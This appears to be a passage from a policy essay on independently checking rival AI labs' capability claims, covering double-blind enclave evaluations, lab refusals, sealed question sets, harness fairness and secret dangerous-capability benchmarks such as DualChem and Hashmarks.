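The exercise showed that rivals can agree on access within weeks and publish unflattering results about themselves. Neither company appears to have announced a second round, though Anthropic worked on releasing its test materials for others to use.

In an August 2026 pilot, Google let outsiders test one of its models without seeing their questions or revealing the model's weights, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, the AI auditing group, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Both ran their prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside enclaves with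 GPUs. A 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK's AISI had used GPT-2, an old public model, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

This is progress, because *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had identified evaluators as the side that existing methods protected worst. But the pilot involved one lab, a small model and Google's cloud, and Google was among the early funders of OpenMined's software. For a joint claim, the enclaves should run on machines that neither lab owns.

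The review of the two disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis is the only current case in which one group is examining both labs' claims. The group is reading the proofs but not testing the models. One member, Impagliazzo, told AFP that when a person solves a problem, the thought process they share is often more valuable than the solution, and that access to the AI model is "the closest we can get to that", The Standard reported. That is a good argument for running the models as well as reading their proofs.

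### Objections

Labs may refuse to take part, and hardly anyone can force them to. But testers can buy access to a released model without permission, so a refusal mainly prevents them from checking whether the labs reached the capability independently, when they reached it, and any claim about an internal system.

A lab's refusal to take part in the test would also be evidence. Suppose that labs refuse 20% of the time when their claim is true and 60% of the time when it is exaggerated. An observer who thought a claim was 67% likely to be true should then lower that to 40% after a refusal. Labs would find it easier to sign up before they have a result to protect, which is when ATLAS and CMS agreed on their statistical methods.

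The testers also can't reuse the sealed set once a lab has seen it, and a lab's servers receive every question sent through its ordinary interface. In the example, replacing the 200 used lemmas would cost $200,000, less than the computing for the test. The testers could use the 80 spare lemmas to check another pair of models, though only to within about 15 points. The body can still publish the used questions so that anyone can look for mistakes.

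New models may come out before a test finishes, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which lab is ahead today. Claude Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 by about two months, roughly as long as the 60 days in the example, and GPT-5 came out before OpenAI and Anthropic had published their 2025 results. But a joint claim is about particular versions at a particular time, so a verdict on them stays true after newer models appear. Most of the 60 days are also spent on preparation, so if the lemmas had stayed in an enclave, the testers could run a new model on all 200 in both harnesses in six days, for up to $120,000.

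No common harness can be completely fair, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed, so the procedure also tests each model in its own lab's harness. If the models tie in one kind of harness and differ by 20 points in the other, the second verdict should state both results, because buyers and attackers will care about different rows of the table. A lab could still gain an advantage by working on its harness for months while its rival spends a week, so the agreement in step 1 should also limit how much preparation each lab may do.

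Some capabilities, such as helping to make chemical weapons, are too dangerous to test in public. For these, testers can publish the verdicts and keep the tasks and answers secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one such test, DualChem, which has 600 held-out chemistry questions. The data company Scale AI wrote it with the US government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), and has used it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best models got about 67% right. With 600 shared questions, testers could show that two equally capable models are within about 5 points of each other, if their results differ on a fifth of the questions.

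That would still be a result about answering questions. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn much from such tests about anything outside the specific settings tested, and a novice in a laboratory is a very different setting.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing the questions of a test of dangerous capabilities with only the hashes of the correct answers, which would let more people take part. A tester hashes the model's answer and checks whether it matches the published hash. This works only for answers that have one exact form and are too long to guess. The questions may also reveal sensitive information.

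For the most dangerous capabilities, a private test by a government institute is safer, but outsiders can't inspect its questions or marking. A second institute, such as the UK's AISI, could write its own questions for the same written claim and retest both models. If the two institutes disagreed about which labs had passed, the public would at least learn that one of the tests was unreliable.
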